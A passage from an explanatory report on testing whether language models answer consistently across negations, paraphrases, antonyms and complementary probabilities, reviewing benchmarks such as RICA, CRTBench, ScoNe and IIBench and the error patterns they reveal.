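Set-level scores from benchmarks with different set sizes therefore cannot be compared directly. A model that made independent errors and answered about 90% of questions correctly would pass 60.3% of sets of five, as GPT-5.4-mini did on Gu and Chen's, but only about 9% of sets of 24. Someone comparing these scores might conclude that the benchmark with larger sets was much harder, although its questions were equally hard.

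One correction is to use the geometric mean, which does not shrink merely because there are more questions. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested each fact together with about eight related facts. They sampled several answers to every question, multiplied the shares of right answers for the m related facts, and raised the product to the power 1/m. This method needs several answers per question. With only one, every share is 0 or 1, so the geometric mean equals the set-level score, which is 1 if all the answers are right and 0 otherwise.

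A simpler solution is to score the same number of variants in each benchmark. If a model gets 23 of 24 variants right, five drawn at random will all be right 79% of the time (19/24). Averaging this figure over the sets gives a score that can be compared with one from sets of five. This corrects for the number of variants but not for their difficulty, and contrapositives are harder than paraphrases.

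Set size also affects the margin of error, because the variants in a set are not independent evidence. The number that matters is the number of sets. For a set-level score p from N sets, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

GPT-5.4-mini's score on 350 sets has a margin of error of ±5.1 points. The same score on the 2020 probes would have a margin of about 12 points, because their 14,400 sentences come from only 60 axioms.

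### Separate conversations

A tester can put all the variants to a model in one conversation or start a new conversation for each. Filbry and colleagues tried both methods with questions about future events. Their 30 scenarios tested three rules: the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, two wordings of the same claim should get the same probability, and a stricter claim should never get a higher probability than a looser one. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who was not a Democrat would win. It gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance of a death toll in "four figures".

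When the questions in a scenario were asked in separate conversations, the three models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. When the questions were all asked in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, Gemini broke the rules in only 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30.

The violation rates are high partly because the test is strict. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, even one percentage point, and used a temperature of 0.7, which lets answers vary at random. Some of the pairs are also not quite equivalent. Courts can "block" a rule temporarily and never "strike down" the rule, so a model may reasonably give those two events different probabilities. None of this explains answers of 35% for a blockade of Taiwan and 88% for no blockade.

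Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found the same effect of asking questions together. They asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share price falling by more than a certain amount the next day. The answers were more consistent when each query asked about an event and its opposite than when each event had its own session. Pairing largely unrelated events made the answers less consistent, so the improvement did not come simply from asking two questions at once. When one query covered all 14 events, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

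Each variant in a probe set should normally go in a separate conversation. In a shared conversation, the model can look back at its first answer and make the second one match, so the test measures whether it can stay consistent with an answer it can see. People who ask the same question in different words on different days don't benefit from that check. The rest of the prompt should stay the same for every variant. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, adding irrelevant notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the forecasts less consistent, and some notes increased the inconsistency tenfold.

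### Noise, paraphrases and constant replies

Models can give different answers to the same question, so some apparent contradictions are only random variation. Setting the temperature to 0, as Gu and Chen did where the model allowed it, removes most of this variation. Otherwise, the tester can ask each variant several times. If answers vary as much within one wording as between wordings, the wording is not the cause.

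There is often little noise to remove. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, and averaging the runs made its forecasts only slightly more consistent. Repeating a prompt measures only the random variation in the answers to that prompt, so a model that gives a steady answer may still change it when the prompt changes. Xu and colleagues picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

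The next control is a plain paraphrase, which serves the same purpose as Gu and Chen's passive sentences. If a model makes as many mistakes on the paraphrase as on the negation, the negation probably isn't causing them.

The set also needs variants with the opposite answer, to catch a model that always gives the same reply. Gu and Chen add "not" to create these variants, which catches a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no". This would not catch a model that always answers "cannot be determined" in sets where that answer is right. Including a few sets for each possible answer catches that model too.

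### Probabilities that should add up to one

Stated probabilities allow a finer test than right and wrong. If q is the probability a model gives to a claim, the complement discrepancy is

δ = q(claim) + q(opposite) − 1

A consistent model has δ = 0. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its opposite, δ is 0.2, and at least one of those probabilities is too high. Because A and B may find it equally hard, the opposite of "A finds it harder than B" has to be "A does not find it harder than B". The probabilities of "harder" and "easier" can add up to less than 1 without any inconsistency.

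Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, made this the main measure of their study. They were interested in simulations of public opinion, in which many copies of a model play people who influence one another. Each simulated person, or agent, sees a claim, the probability it currently gives that claim and its neighbours' probabilities, and then states a new probability. To turn a request into its complement, they replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p, and left any factual evidence unchanged.

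In one example, a sealed box holds one token, either red or blue. In the first request, the claim is that the token is red, the agent starts at 0.25, and its four neighbours are at 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. In the second, the claim is that the token is blue, the agent starts at 0.75, and the neighbours are at 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Both requests contain the same information, so the two answers should add up to 1.

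The paired answers often did not add up to 1. Imel and Qi tested three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. On 2,304 agent states taken from a running simulation, Qwen's paired answers added up to 1.18 on average. Their average distance from 1 was 0.19, so nearly all of the discrepancy came from sums above 1. But when Imel and Qi showed Qwen the original source of the information again, the average sum fell to 0.89, so the model does not simply overrate every claim it sees.

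A separate test with 48 real claims from fact-checkers shows why both averages are needed. The signed average was 0.19 again, but the average size was 0.33, because positive and negative discrepancies partly cancelled. For claims the fact-checkers had found false, the signed average was only 0.02, which looks like near-perfect consistency, but the average size was 0.29. Some of the negated claims also differed from the originals in tense or in words such as "may", so part of the discrepancy may come from the test itself.

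To rule this out, Imel and Qi built 24 artificial situations like the one with the token, each with exactly two possible outcomes. They described both outcomes without negative words ("red" and "blue") and wrote a paraphrase of each description as a baseline. All three models failed this test too. Depending on the model and on whether it saw evidence, the complement discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change caused by paraphrasing. Replacing "blue" with "not red" increased the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma, so trouble with the word "not" cannot be the main cause.

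The average discrepancy doesn't show how unevenly the errors were spread across pairs. When Qwen could see a record of the true outcome, its average discrepancy was 0.17, but 215 of its 288 pairs added up to exactly 1. The other 73 must therefore have been off by about 0.67 on average.

Random variation explains little of this. Imel and Qi distinguish two quantities, where X and Y are the answers to the two requests:

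- The mean discrepancy, |mean(X) + mean(Y) − 1|, compares the average answers.
- The single-draw discrepancy, the average of |X + Y − 1|, compares individual answers.

Suppose each answer is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Both means are 0.5, so the mean discrepancy is 0. But a pair of individual answers adds up to 0.4 a quarter of the time, 1.0 half of the time and 1.6 a quarter of the time, so the single-draw discrepancy is 0.3. Averaging many answers would remove this kind of inconsistency, but it did not remove the one in the study. In six of the situations, with 80 answers to each request, the two discrepancies were the same in every case except Llama with evidence, where they were 0.168 and 0.184. Qwen with evidence gave the same answer all 80 times.

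The errors also carried over into later rounds. Imel and Qi started two simulated populations as mirror images, one discussing each claim, and after five rounds they were no longer mirror images for any of the models. (Averaging the paired answers in each round forces them to match.)

The models were small, with three or four billion parameters, and had to reply with a single number and no visible reasoning, so the study is weak evidence of how large the discrepancy would be in a leading model.

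### Consistency checks for forecasts

These checks suit forecasts, because nobody knows the right answers yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models on ten rules, two of which match the variants in a probe set. The negation rule is F(P) + F(¬P) = 1, where F is the forecast probability, and the paraphrase rule is F(P) = F(Q) when P and Q mean the same thing. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and the models answered each one separately.

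Paleka and colleagues did not count every deviation, because a forecast of 48% one day and 50% the next is no great fault. They treated the forecasts as betting odds and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee whatever happened. For the negation rule, with forecasts p for the claim and q for its negation, the profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

A pair of forecasts fails if V is at least 0.01, about the value for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their V is about 0.057. This makes sense because the difference between a 1% chance and an 11% chance matters more to most decisions than the difference between 50% and 60%.

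OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the prediction-market questions and the paraphrase check on 56%. On the news questions, it failed 52% and 53%. These rates give no sign that negation was harder for o1-mini than paraphrase. Imel and Qi's models, by contrast, did much worse on the complement than on the paraphrase. This difference shows why a negation score should be read against a paraphrase baseline.

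A forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies both rules perfectly but is useless. Paleka and colleagues compared models' results on the checks with their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Models that did worse on the negation check tended to make worse forecasts on the prediction-market questions (a correlation of 0.60), but slightly better ones on the news questions (−0.36). Another check requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of both. Results on this check were a better guide to forecast quality, with correlations of 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions.

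Current models still give inconsistent forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They too measured the profit a bettor could guarantee, but per dollar staked, which for a single pair of opposites is half of δ. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while the models' Brier scores differed by only about a tenth. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Like the set-level score, this measure depends on how many events the tester asks about, because adding an event can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

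## Working out from the errors what the model ignores

The pattern of a model's errors often reveals their cause, which a score alone doesn't show. The counting rule gives the right word for each of the 24 cracks variants, so a tester can work out in advance which variants a model with a particular fault would get wrong, then compare that prediction with a real model's answers.

### Five imaginary models

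The results in the next table are calculations of this kind, not published findings. They describe five imaginary models that know the axiom but each have one fault:

- **Positive word:** it always chooses "easier", "better" or "more".
- **No "not":** it reads "does not find it" as "finds it".
- **No antonyms:** it treats "be blocked by cracks" as if it were "slip through cracks".
- **Neither:** it overlooks both "not" and antonyms.
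- **No order:** it answers every variant as if the entities were in their original order.

Each cell has three marks, for the original order, the premise swap and the conclusion swap.

| Form | Positive word | No "not" | No antonyms | Neither | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ✗✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✗✗ |
| Negation | ✓✗✗ | ✗✗✗ | ✓✓✓ | ✗✗✗ | ✓✗✗ |
| Antonym | ✓✗✗ | ✓✓✓ | ✗✗✗ | ✗✗✗ | ✓✗✗ |
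| Paraphrase | ✗✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✗✗ |
| Paraphrase inversion | ✓✗✗ | ✓✓✓ | ✗✗✗ | ✗✗✗ | ✓✗✗ |
| Negation antonym | ✗✓✓ | ✗✗✗ | ✗✗✗ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✗✗ |
| Negation paraphrase | ✓✗✗ | ✗✗✗ | ✓✓✓ | ✗✗✗ | ✓✗✗ |
| Negation paraphrase inversion | ✗✓✓ | ✗✗✗ | ✗✗✗ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✗✗ |
| Number right | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Four of the five models score exactly 50%, the average score for guessing, but they are not guessing. A guesser would almost never match any one of these columns in all 24 places.

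The last four columns follow from one rule. Every "not", antonym and swap reverses the right word, so a model that overlooks one reversal gives the wrong word, and a model that overlooks two gives the right one again. If a variant contains i reversals that the model overlooks, its answer has the sign

s × (−1)^i

where s is the sign of the right word. The answer is right when i is even.

A model that ignores entity order can score anywhere from 8 to 16 out of 24. It gives the same answer to all three orders of a form, but the right word is the same for the two swaps and different for the original. On each of the eight forms, it therefore gets one right if its answer fits the original order and two if its answer fits the swaps. With a fourth order added, in which the entities trade places in both halves, the model scores exactly 16 out of 32, because the positive word is right for two orders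 of each form and the negative word for the other two.

A model may also fail to track the entities in only one half of the sentence. If it always treats A as the wider one, it fails only on the premise swap (✓✗✓). If it always treats the conclusion as being about A, it fails only on the conclusion swap (✓✓✗). Either model scores 16 of 24, or 67%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding. Adding the fourth order lowers both scores to 50%.

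Unlike antonyms and negations, paraphrases don't reverse the correct answer. A model that can't interpret "fitting into openings" would probably choose at random rather than consistently pick the wrong word. It would get the 12 variants without a paraphrase right and about half of the other 12, or about 18 of the 24. Accuracy near 50% on a group of variants may therefore mean that the model is choosing at random, while accuracy near 0% means that it is following a wrong rule.

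### Scores far below guessing

Real models do score near 0% on some groups. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested whether models account for the way "not" reverses some entailments. For example, "holding flowers" entails "holding plants", but "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers". The test pairs differed in one noun, and half of them were entailments. A version of BERT trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" and 2.2% of the pairs with it. Its average over the whole test would be 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it nearly always gave the answer that would have been right without the "not".

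The model had little chance to learn otherwise, since only 38 pairs in its training collection had a negation in both sentences.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses such groups, planned in advance. The researchers suspected that models accept any second sentence whose words all appear in the first. For this shortcut and each of two narrower versions, they wrote five sentence templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. Four models, including BERT, scored nearly 100% where the shortcut works and mostly below 10% where it fails. Guessing would give 50%.

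One template tests entity order. "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer called the judge", but BERT accepted every such pair. On another template with the same words in both sentences, BERT was right 39% of the time. Even a group designed around a single shortcut can therefore combine several error patterns, so a tester should check each template separately before naming the fault.

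### Errors that cancel out

A model that ignores both "not" and antonyms is the easiest to misjudge. It answers correctly on the original and on variants that add "not" and also swap in an antonym, but incorrectly on variants that make only one of these changes.

| | No antonym | Antonym | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "not" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| "Not" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

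A tester who compared only the variants with and without "not" would find a score of 50% in both groups and conclude that negation makes no difference. Comparing only the variants with and without antonyms would give the same result. The fault appears only when the tester sorts by both negation and antonyms. The full marks in the lower right cell are also misleading, because they make it look as if the model has no trouble with the hardest sentences.

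She, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *ScoNe*, used this kind of comparison on real models. They extended Geiger and colleagues' test to sets of six, with up to two negations per sentence, only some of which affect the inference. For example, the "not" in "the cowboy did not fall off a horse" affects what can be inferred about racehorses, but the one in "the competition was not too important" doesn't. The table compares an imaginary model that ignores all negations, which She and colleagues used as a baseline, with two real models from the early 2020s, OpenAI's InstructGPT and a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa.

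| Negations in the sentence | Ignores negation | InstructGPT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| One, irrelevant | 100% | 97% | 88% |
| Two, both irrelevant | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Two, both relevant | 100% | 89% | 9% |
| One, relevant | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| One relevant, one irrelevant | 0% | 43% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 82% | 82% |

InstructGPT and DeBERTa have the same average score but opposite faults. InstructGPT did well on sentences where a model could ignore the negations and still be right, including those in which two relevant negations cancel out. But a model that always ignored negations would score 0% on the last two kinds of sentence, so InstructGPT must have sometimes applied them.

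DeBERTa's training had included sentences with a single relevant "not". It learned to reverse the answer when it met a relevant negation and to ignore irrelevant ones. But when there were two relevant negations, it still reversed the answer only once. Further training on ScoNe's examples raised its accuracy to 100% on all six kinds of example, and *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports the same for RoBERTa-large.

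A model may also have a fault in one task but not in others. When She and colleagues turned the same kind of reasoning into short stories for InstructGPT to finish, 92% of its endings fitted the story without worked examples and 95% with them. One story began with Glen finding out that he has to take a calculus course, and its versions differed in whether he is a fan of learning maths. So InstructGPT could use "not" when continuing a story, but often failed to when judging whether one sentence followed from another.

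A result for "not" does not necessarily apply to other negations either. Tan and Blanco collected 214 English expressions of negation, including "unable", "without" and "no longer", but the cracks set uses only one of them.

### The preference for positive words

RICA's results look most like those of the first imaginary model. Zhou and colleagues found that the models, which scored around 50% without extra training, usually chose the positive word of a pair. They preferred "more" to "less" 94% of the time and "better" to "worse" 93% of the time, while the figure for "easier" against "harder" was 81%. As a result, RoBERTa-large was right on 89.9% of the probes that called for a positive word and 12.2% of those that called for a negative one.

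Those two figures also show how little the rest of the sentence affected RoBERTa-large's choice. The model was right on only 12.2% of the probes that needed a negative word, so it chose the positive word on the other 87.8%. It chose the positive word about as often when that word was right.

| | Chose the positive word when it was right | Chose the positive word when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
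| RoBERTa-base | 87.2% | 87.5% | −0.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.1 |
| ALBERT | 73.4% | 75.4% | −2.0 |
| GPT-2 | 77.7% | 79.1% | −1.4 |
| People | 83.1% | 13.7% | 69.4 |

The difference would be 100 points for a model that always answered correctly and 0 for one that ignored the sentence. All four models were close to 0. ALBERT had a weaker preference for positive words than RoBERTa but was no better at the task.

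People were right on 83.1% of the probes that needed a positive word and 86.3% of those that needed a negative one. The revised version of the paper gives higher figures, 90.0% and 93.8%, probably because it counts the majority answer to each probe. People were slightly better with negative words in both versions, so the models did not simply share a human bias.

Zhou and colleagues suspect word frequency is the cause, because the positive words are about five times as common as their opposites in Google's collection of books. A model trained to predict missing words would then strongly favor "more" by default, and the premise would have to outweigh that preference.

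The preference also hides any other fault. Of the 60 axioms from 2020, 30 have a positive word in their original wording and 30 have a negative one, so a model that always chose the positive word would get exactly half of each type of variant right, whether or not it could interpret "not". The models did score about the same on every type before extra training, but that doesn't show that they handled negation as well as paraphrase.

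### Similar habits in newer models

Later chat models have shown a similar preference. For *More or Less Wrong* (2025), Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi wrote 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems, for example about the hours that two people spend cleaning. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. The researchers counted how often each model chose "more" when that was wrong, which is the quantity in the second column of figures in the table above. With neutral wording before the problem, the rate ranged from 26% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the small open model Qwen2.5-3B.

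Letting the models reason step by step reduced most of these error rates to below 30%. Some of the remaining errors were scoring mistakes. When a model had to give its reasoning and answer in a fixed format, it sometimes worked out correctly that the second person spent more, but reported that the first person spent less. This was true, but the scoring program counted "less" as a wrong answer about the second person. Testers should therefore read some full replies before concluding that a model has a bias.

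The order in which a question names two entities can also bias a model's answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. A model might choose the Nile because it knows the lengths, because the Nile is more famous, because its name often occurs near words like "longest", or because the question mentions it first. To separate these explanations, they sorted the questions into 16 groups, one for each combination of the four factors, and sampled equally from each group.

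The order of the entities was the strongest shortcut for every model. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model tended to pick, while fame and word associations had much smaller effects. The models also did better when asked for the larger entity than when asked for the smaller one, although the gap was negligible for Qwen3-32B, one of the largest models tested. Because RICA uses invented names, fame can't explain a model's answers there, but position still can.

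Language models tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with the questioner, as people often do. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards "no" instead, even when "no" meant agreement.

A tester can separate such a habit from the model's judgment by asking the question both ways. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, did this with moral questions, for example whether what someone did was wrong and whether it was right. Applied to the cracks set, let q₁ be the share of answers that imply "harder" when the question is "Does A find it harder than B?", and q₂ the share that imply "harder" when the question is "Does A find it easier than B?" Then

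judgment = (q₁ + q₂) / 2

habit = (q₁ − q₂) / 2

A model that always says "no" has q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1, so its judgment is 0.5, which favours neither answer, and its habit is −0.5. A model that is always right has a judgment of 1 and a habit of 0. Huang and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in six languages. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language, with an average habit of −0.11. With that habit, a model with a judgment of 0.8 would have q₁ = 0.69 and q₂ = 0.91, a gap of 22 percentage points between two ways of asking the same thing.

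With comparisons, "no" to both questions may simply mean a tie, so the tester should also ask about that case.

Asking the model to choose between two full statements avoids a bias towards "yes" or "no", but can leave other biases. In Huang and colleagues' study, models slightly favoured the statement listed second and the one that repeated the question's key word. The tester therefore has to vary the order of the statements and the wording of the question.

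A tester who scores only the first word of a reply to a negative question can wrongly conclude that the model ignored "not". Huang and colleagues used a fixed rule to interpret the opening "yes" or "no" of each reply and another model to judge the whole sentence. The two readings disagreed for 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions, but for 31.3% of replies to questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" A closer check of the disagreements over negative questions nearly always supported the reading of the whole sentence.

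### Supplying the missing fact

The models of 2020 may have had trouble with RICA because they lacked everyday knowledge. Zhou and colleagues tested this with probes that supplied the missing fact, such as that glass is more transparent than stone. These probes already contained "more", the correct word for the conclusion.

The model was almost perfect when it could repeat the word from the fact. But when an added "not" made the opposite word correct, it did worse than it had without the fact. So the fact affected its answers, but more knowledge did not make it better at the inference.

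Copying would explain both results, since a model that copied "more" would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. A model that applied the fact but ignored "not" would give the same answers. A tester could tell the two apart by swapping the entities in the conclusion, as in "so B is ____ transparent than A", without adding "not". The copying model would still answer "more", but the model that applied the fact would correctly answer "less".

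The chat models Shafiei and colleagues tested were also biased towards words in the prompt. Putting "less" in the question made them wrongly answer "less" more often, and "equal", which they had rarely chosen by mistake, became a common error. Including a possible answer in the question can therefore change the result.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated how strongly each word in a sentence influenced BERT's output. The three most influential words overall were "than", "not" and "so". This suggests that when a model seems to ignore a negation, the word may still have an effect inside the model but not reverse the answer as it should.

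### Checking the invented names

Confusion over invented names like "prindag" doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Switching from one pair of invented names to another rarely changed a model's answer. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the invented names with common first names in 4,800 probes about social life, and no model's performance changed significantly in any of the three task formats.

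A model that always answers "more" would pass both checks, but together they make it unlikely that the names caused the low scores.

### Why two changes may be easier than one

Zhou and colleagues could compare the types of variant only after they had trained some of the models on RICA's probes. Training left the average near 50%, but it removed most of the preference for positive words in two models. RoBERTa-base, for example, was now right on 45.8% of the probes that needed a positive word and 58.7% of those that needed a negative one. (RoBERTa-large kept most of its preference, at 77.5% and 15.8%.)

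Accuracy was then lowest on the antonym variants, but variants that combined an antonym with "not" were not necessarily harder than simpler ones. This is surprising if each change makes a sentence harder. Zhou and colleagues guess that the models used some pattern in the combined variants that the plain antonym variants lack.

Cancelling errors are another possible explanation, though an untested one. Suppose a model overlooks "not" in a share u of cases and the antonym in a share v, independently of each other, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its accuracy would then be:

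- 1 − u on negation variants
- 1 − v on antonym variants
- (1 − u)(1 − v) + uv on variants with both

The last formula adds the cases in which the model ignores neither change to those in which it ignores both. If u = 0.4 and v = 0.6, accuracy is 60% with "not", 40% with the antonym and 48% with both, so adding "not" to an antonym variant raises accuracy. This happens whenever the model ignores the antonym more than half the time and sometimes ignores "not". RICA's results may well meet this condition, because average accuracy was near 50% and accuracy was lowest on the antonym variants.

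The explanation assumes that the model gets the original wording right every time, which would put its average over the four kinds of variant at 62% in this example. The trained models averaged closer to 50%, so they must have had other faults too.

The two explanations predict different results for individual probe sets. If errors cancel, a model should get the combined variant right when it gets both single-change variants right or both wrong, and it should get the combined variant wrong when it gets only one of them right. If the model is instead using a pattern in the wording of the combined variant, whether it gets that variant right should not depend on the other two in this way. A tester could check this by comparing the model's answers to "does not find it easier to slip through", "finds it easier to be blocked by" and "does not find it harder to be blocked by" for the same pair of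 names.

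## Which rewrites make models contradict themselves, and why

The models of 2020 did badly on nearly every kind of RICA variant, so their scores showed little about which rewrites are hardest. Newer models fail more selectively. Gu and Chen made the most detailed comparison with their benchmark CRTBench, which has 50 sets of five questions for each of seven areas of logic. In April 2026 they ran it on five chat models. They tested two of these both without extra reasoning and with high reasoning effort, a setting in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

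### Scores by rewrite

Each set has a base question and four rewrites, though not always the same four types. The passive rewrite is the control. Each figure is a percentage of the sets that contain that rewrite.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high effort | GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base question right | 98.6 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 98.9 | 92.9 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
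| Whole set right | 96.9 | 89.4 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 60.3 |
| Contraposition | 98.6 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 72.4 |
| Double negation | 98.0 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| Negation flip (one added "not") | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Rewording of "all" or "some" | 90.0 | 83.1 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 78.3 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| De Morgan's laws | 100 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
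| Passive | 99.7 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.7 |

Gu and Chen describe each rewrite score as the share of sets in which the model got both the base question and the rewrite right, but the published figures don't fit that description. GPT-5.4 at high effort got 92.9% of the base questions right. Double negation appears in every set, so the model's score for it could be no higher than that, but the published score is 95.4%. The figures do fit if a rewrite counts as consistent whenever its answer matches the base answer, even when both are wrong.

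On that reading, a model gets a whole set right when its base answer is right and all four rewrites agree with it. For GPT-5.4-mini and the four commonest rewrites, independent errors would give

0.989 × 0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

Allowing for the sets with other rewrites raises the predicted pass rate to 59%, close to the actual 60.3%, so the model's mistakes are scattered across sets. It answered at most 163 rewrites wrongly in the 135 sets where it got the base question right but failed at least one rewrite, so at least 107 of those sets contain exactly one error. The same calculation for o4-mini predicts 93%, but it passed 97%, so its few errors tend to occur in the same sets.

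Only GPT-5.4-mini without extra reasoning had particular trouble with contraposition, scoring 26 points lower on it than on the passive control. The gap was 5 points for GPT-5.4 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on contraposition than on the control. With about 300 sets per rewrite, differences of a point or two mean little.

Mislabelled rewrites also make the comparison less reliable. The "contrapositive" about cats, which is closer to a double negation, comes from the area Gu and Chen call nested negation. If all 50 sets in that area follow the same pattern, about one in six of the 290 contrapositives is mislabelled. But mislabelling can't explain the whole result. GPT-5.4-mini's answers disagreed on 80 contrapositives, so at least 30 of those were in other areas, where the printed examples do turn an "if" sentence around. The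 model therefore failed on at least 12% of the 240 contrapositives in those areas, compared with 1.3% of passive rewrites.

### What extra reasoning changes

High effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's set-level score from 60.3% to 85.4%, mostly by improving its results on contraposition. A prompt telling the model to think step by step raised the score only to 61.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% at both settings because large changes within the total cancelled out.

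| Area | GPT-5.4: whole sets right | GPT-5.4, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or") | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Chains of several facts | 100% | 100% |
| "All" and "some" | 92% | 20% |

Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed every set that required following a chain of facts but failed half the sets with stacked negations, which made up 25 of its 47 failures. With high reasoning effort, it passed 22 more stacked-negation sets and 14 more sets on conditional fallacies and propositional logic, but 36 fewer sets on "all" and "some", so its total did not change.

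The new errors were the 119 "cannot be determined" replies mentioned earlier. GPT-5.4 answered the other 131 questions in this area correctly. Gu and Chen attribute these replies to excessive caution, but the answer key may instead rely on an assumption that the model did not make.

In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "all unicorns are white" implies "some unicorns are white", because the class is assumed to have members. In modern logic the inference fails. "All unicorns are white" means "if anything is a unicorn, it is white", which is true if there are no unicorns, while "some unicorns are white" requires at least one. A model that reasoned carefully in the modern way would answer "cannot be determined" to any question that depends on this inference. Gu and Chen print none of their questions about "all" and "some", so a reader cannot check how many of them depend on it.

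Even if the answer key is wrong, GPT-5.4 was inconsistent. It answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 of the double negations and only 5 of the contrapositives. A model that applied the modern convention consistently would give that answer to every question in a set or to none. Since only five contrapositives got that answer, at most five sets can have it for every question, so at least 35 of the 40 failed sets mix it with definite answers.

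### Does "all" imply "some"?

Better evidence on this point comes from IIBench, a benchmark whose questions are published. *Immediate Inference* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to test inferences from a single premise. Its sentences take the four forms of traditional logic: "all S are P", "no S are P", "some S are P" and "some S are not P". In one task, the model has to accept a premise and decide whether a second sentence about the same two classes must be true, must be false or is undetermined.

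OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1% on this task, compared with 99.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of o3's errors were on four of the twelve combinations.

| Premise | Second sentence | Traditional answer (the key) | Modern answer | o3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All S are P | No S are P | false | undetermined | 22.8% |
| All S are P | Some S are P | true | undetermined | 38.0% |
| No S are P | All S are P | false | undetermined | 35.6% |
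| No S are P | Some S are not P | true | undetermined | 28.6% |
| The other eight combinations | | same | same | 98.8–100% |

These are the four combinations on which the two conventions disagree. On the remaining 735 items, o3 made one mistake. Jiang and colleagues take its results as a sign of "unstable logical standards", and note that it tended to call the matter uncertain. But their answer key follows the traditional convention, while the prompt asks only for "classical categorical logic". Logicians today often use "classical logic" for the modern kind, so most of o3's low score probably comes from this ambiguity.

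o3 did not apply the modern convention throughout either. On the four disputed combinations, it gave the traditional answer to about 31% of the items. When rewriting "all" sentences in a different task, it almost always accepted the step from "all mammals are animals" to "some animals are mammals", which is also valid only if mammals exist.

In the rewriting task, the model receives a premise and the name of one of three operations, and has to write the result. Conversion swaps the premise's two classes. Obversion adds or removes a negation in both the quantity word and the second class. Contraposition swaps the classes and negates both.

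| Operation and example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
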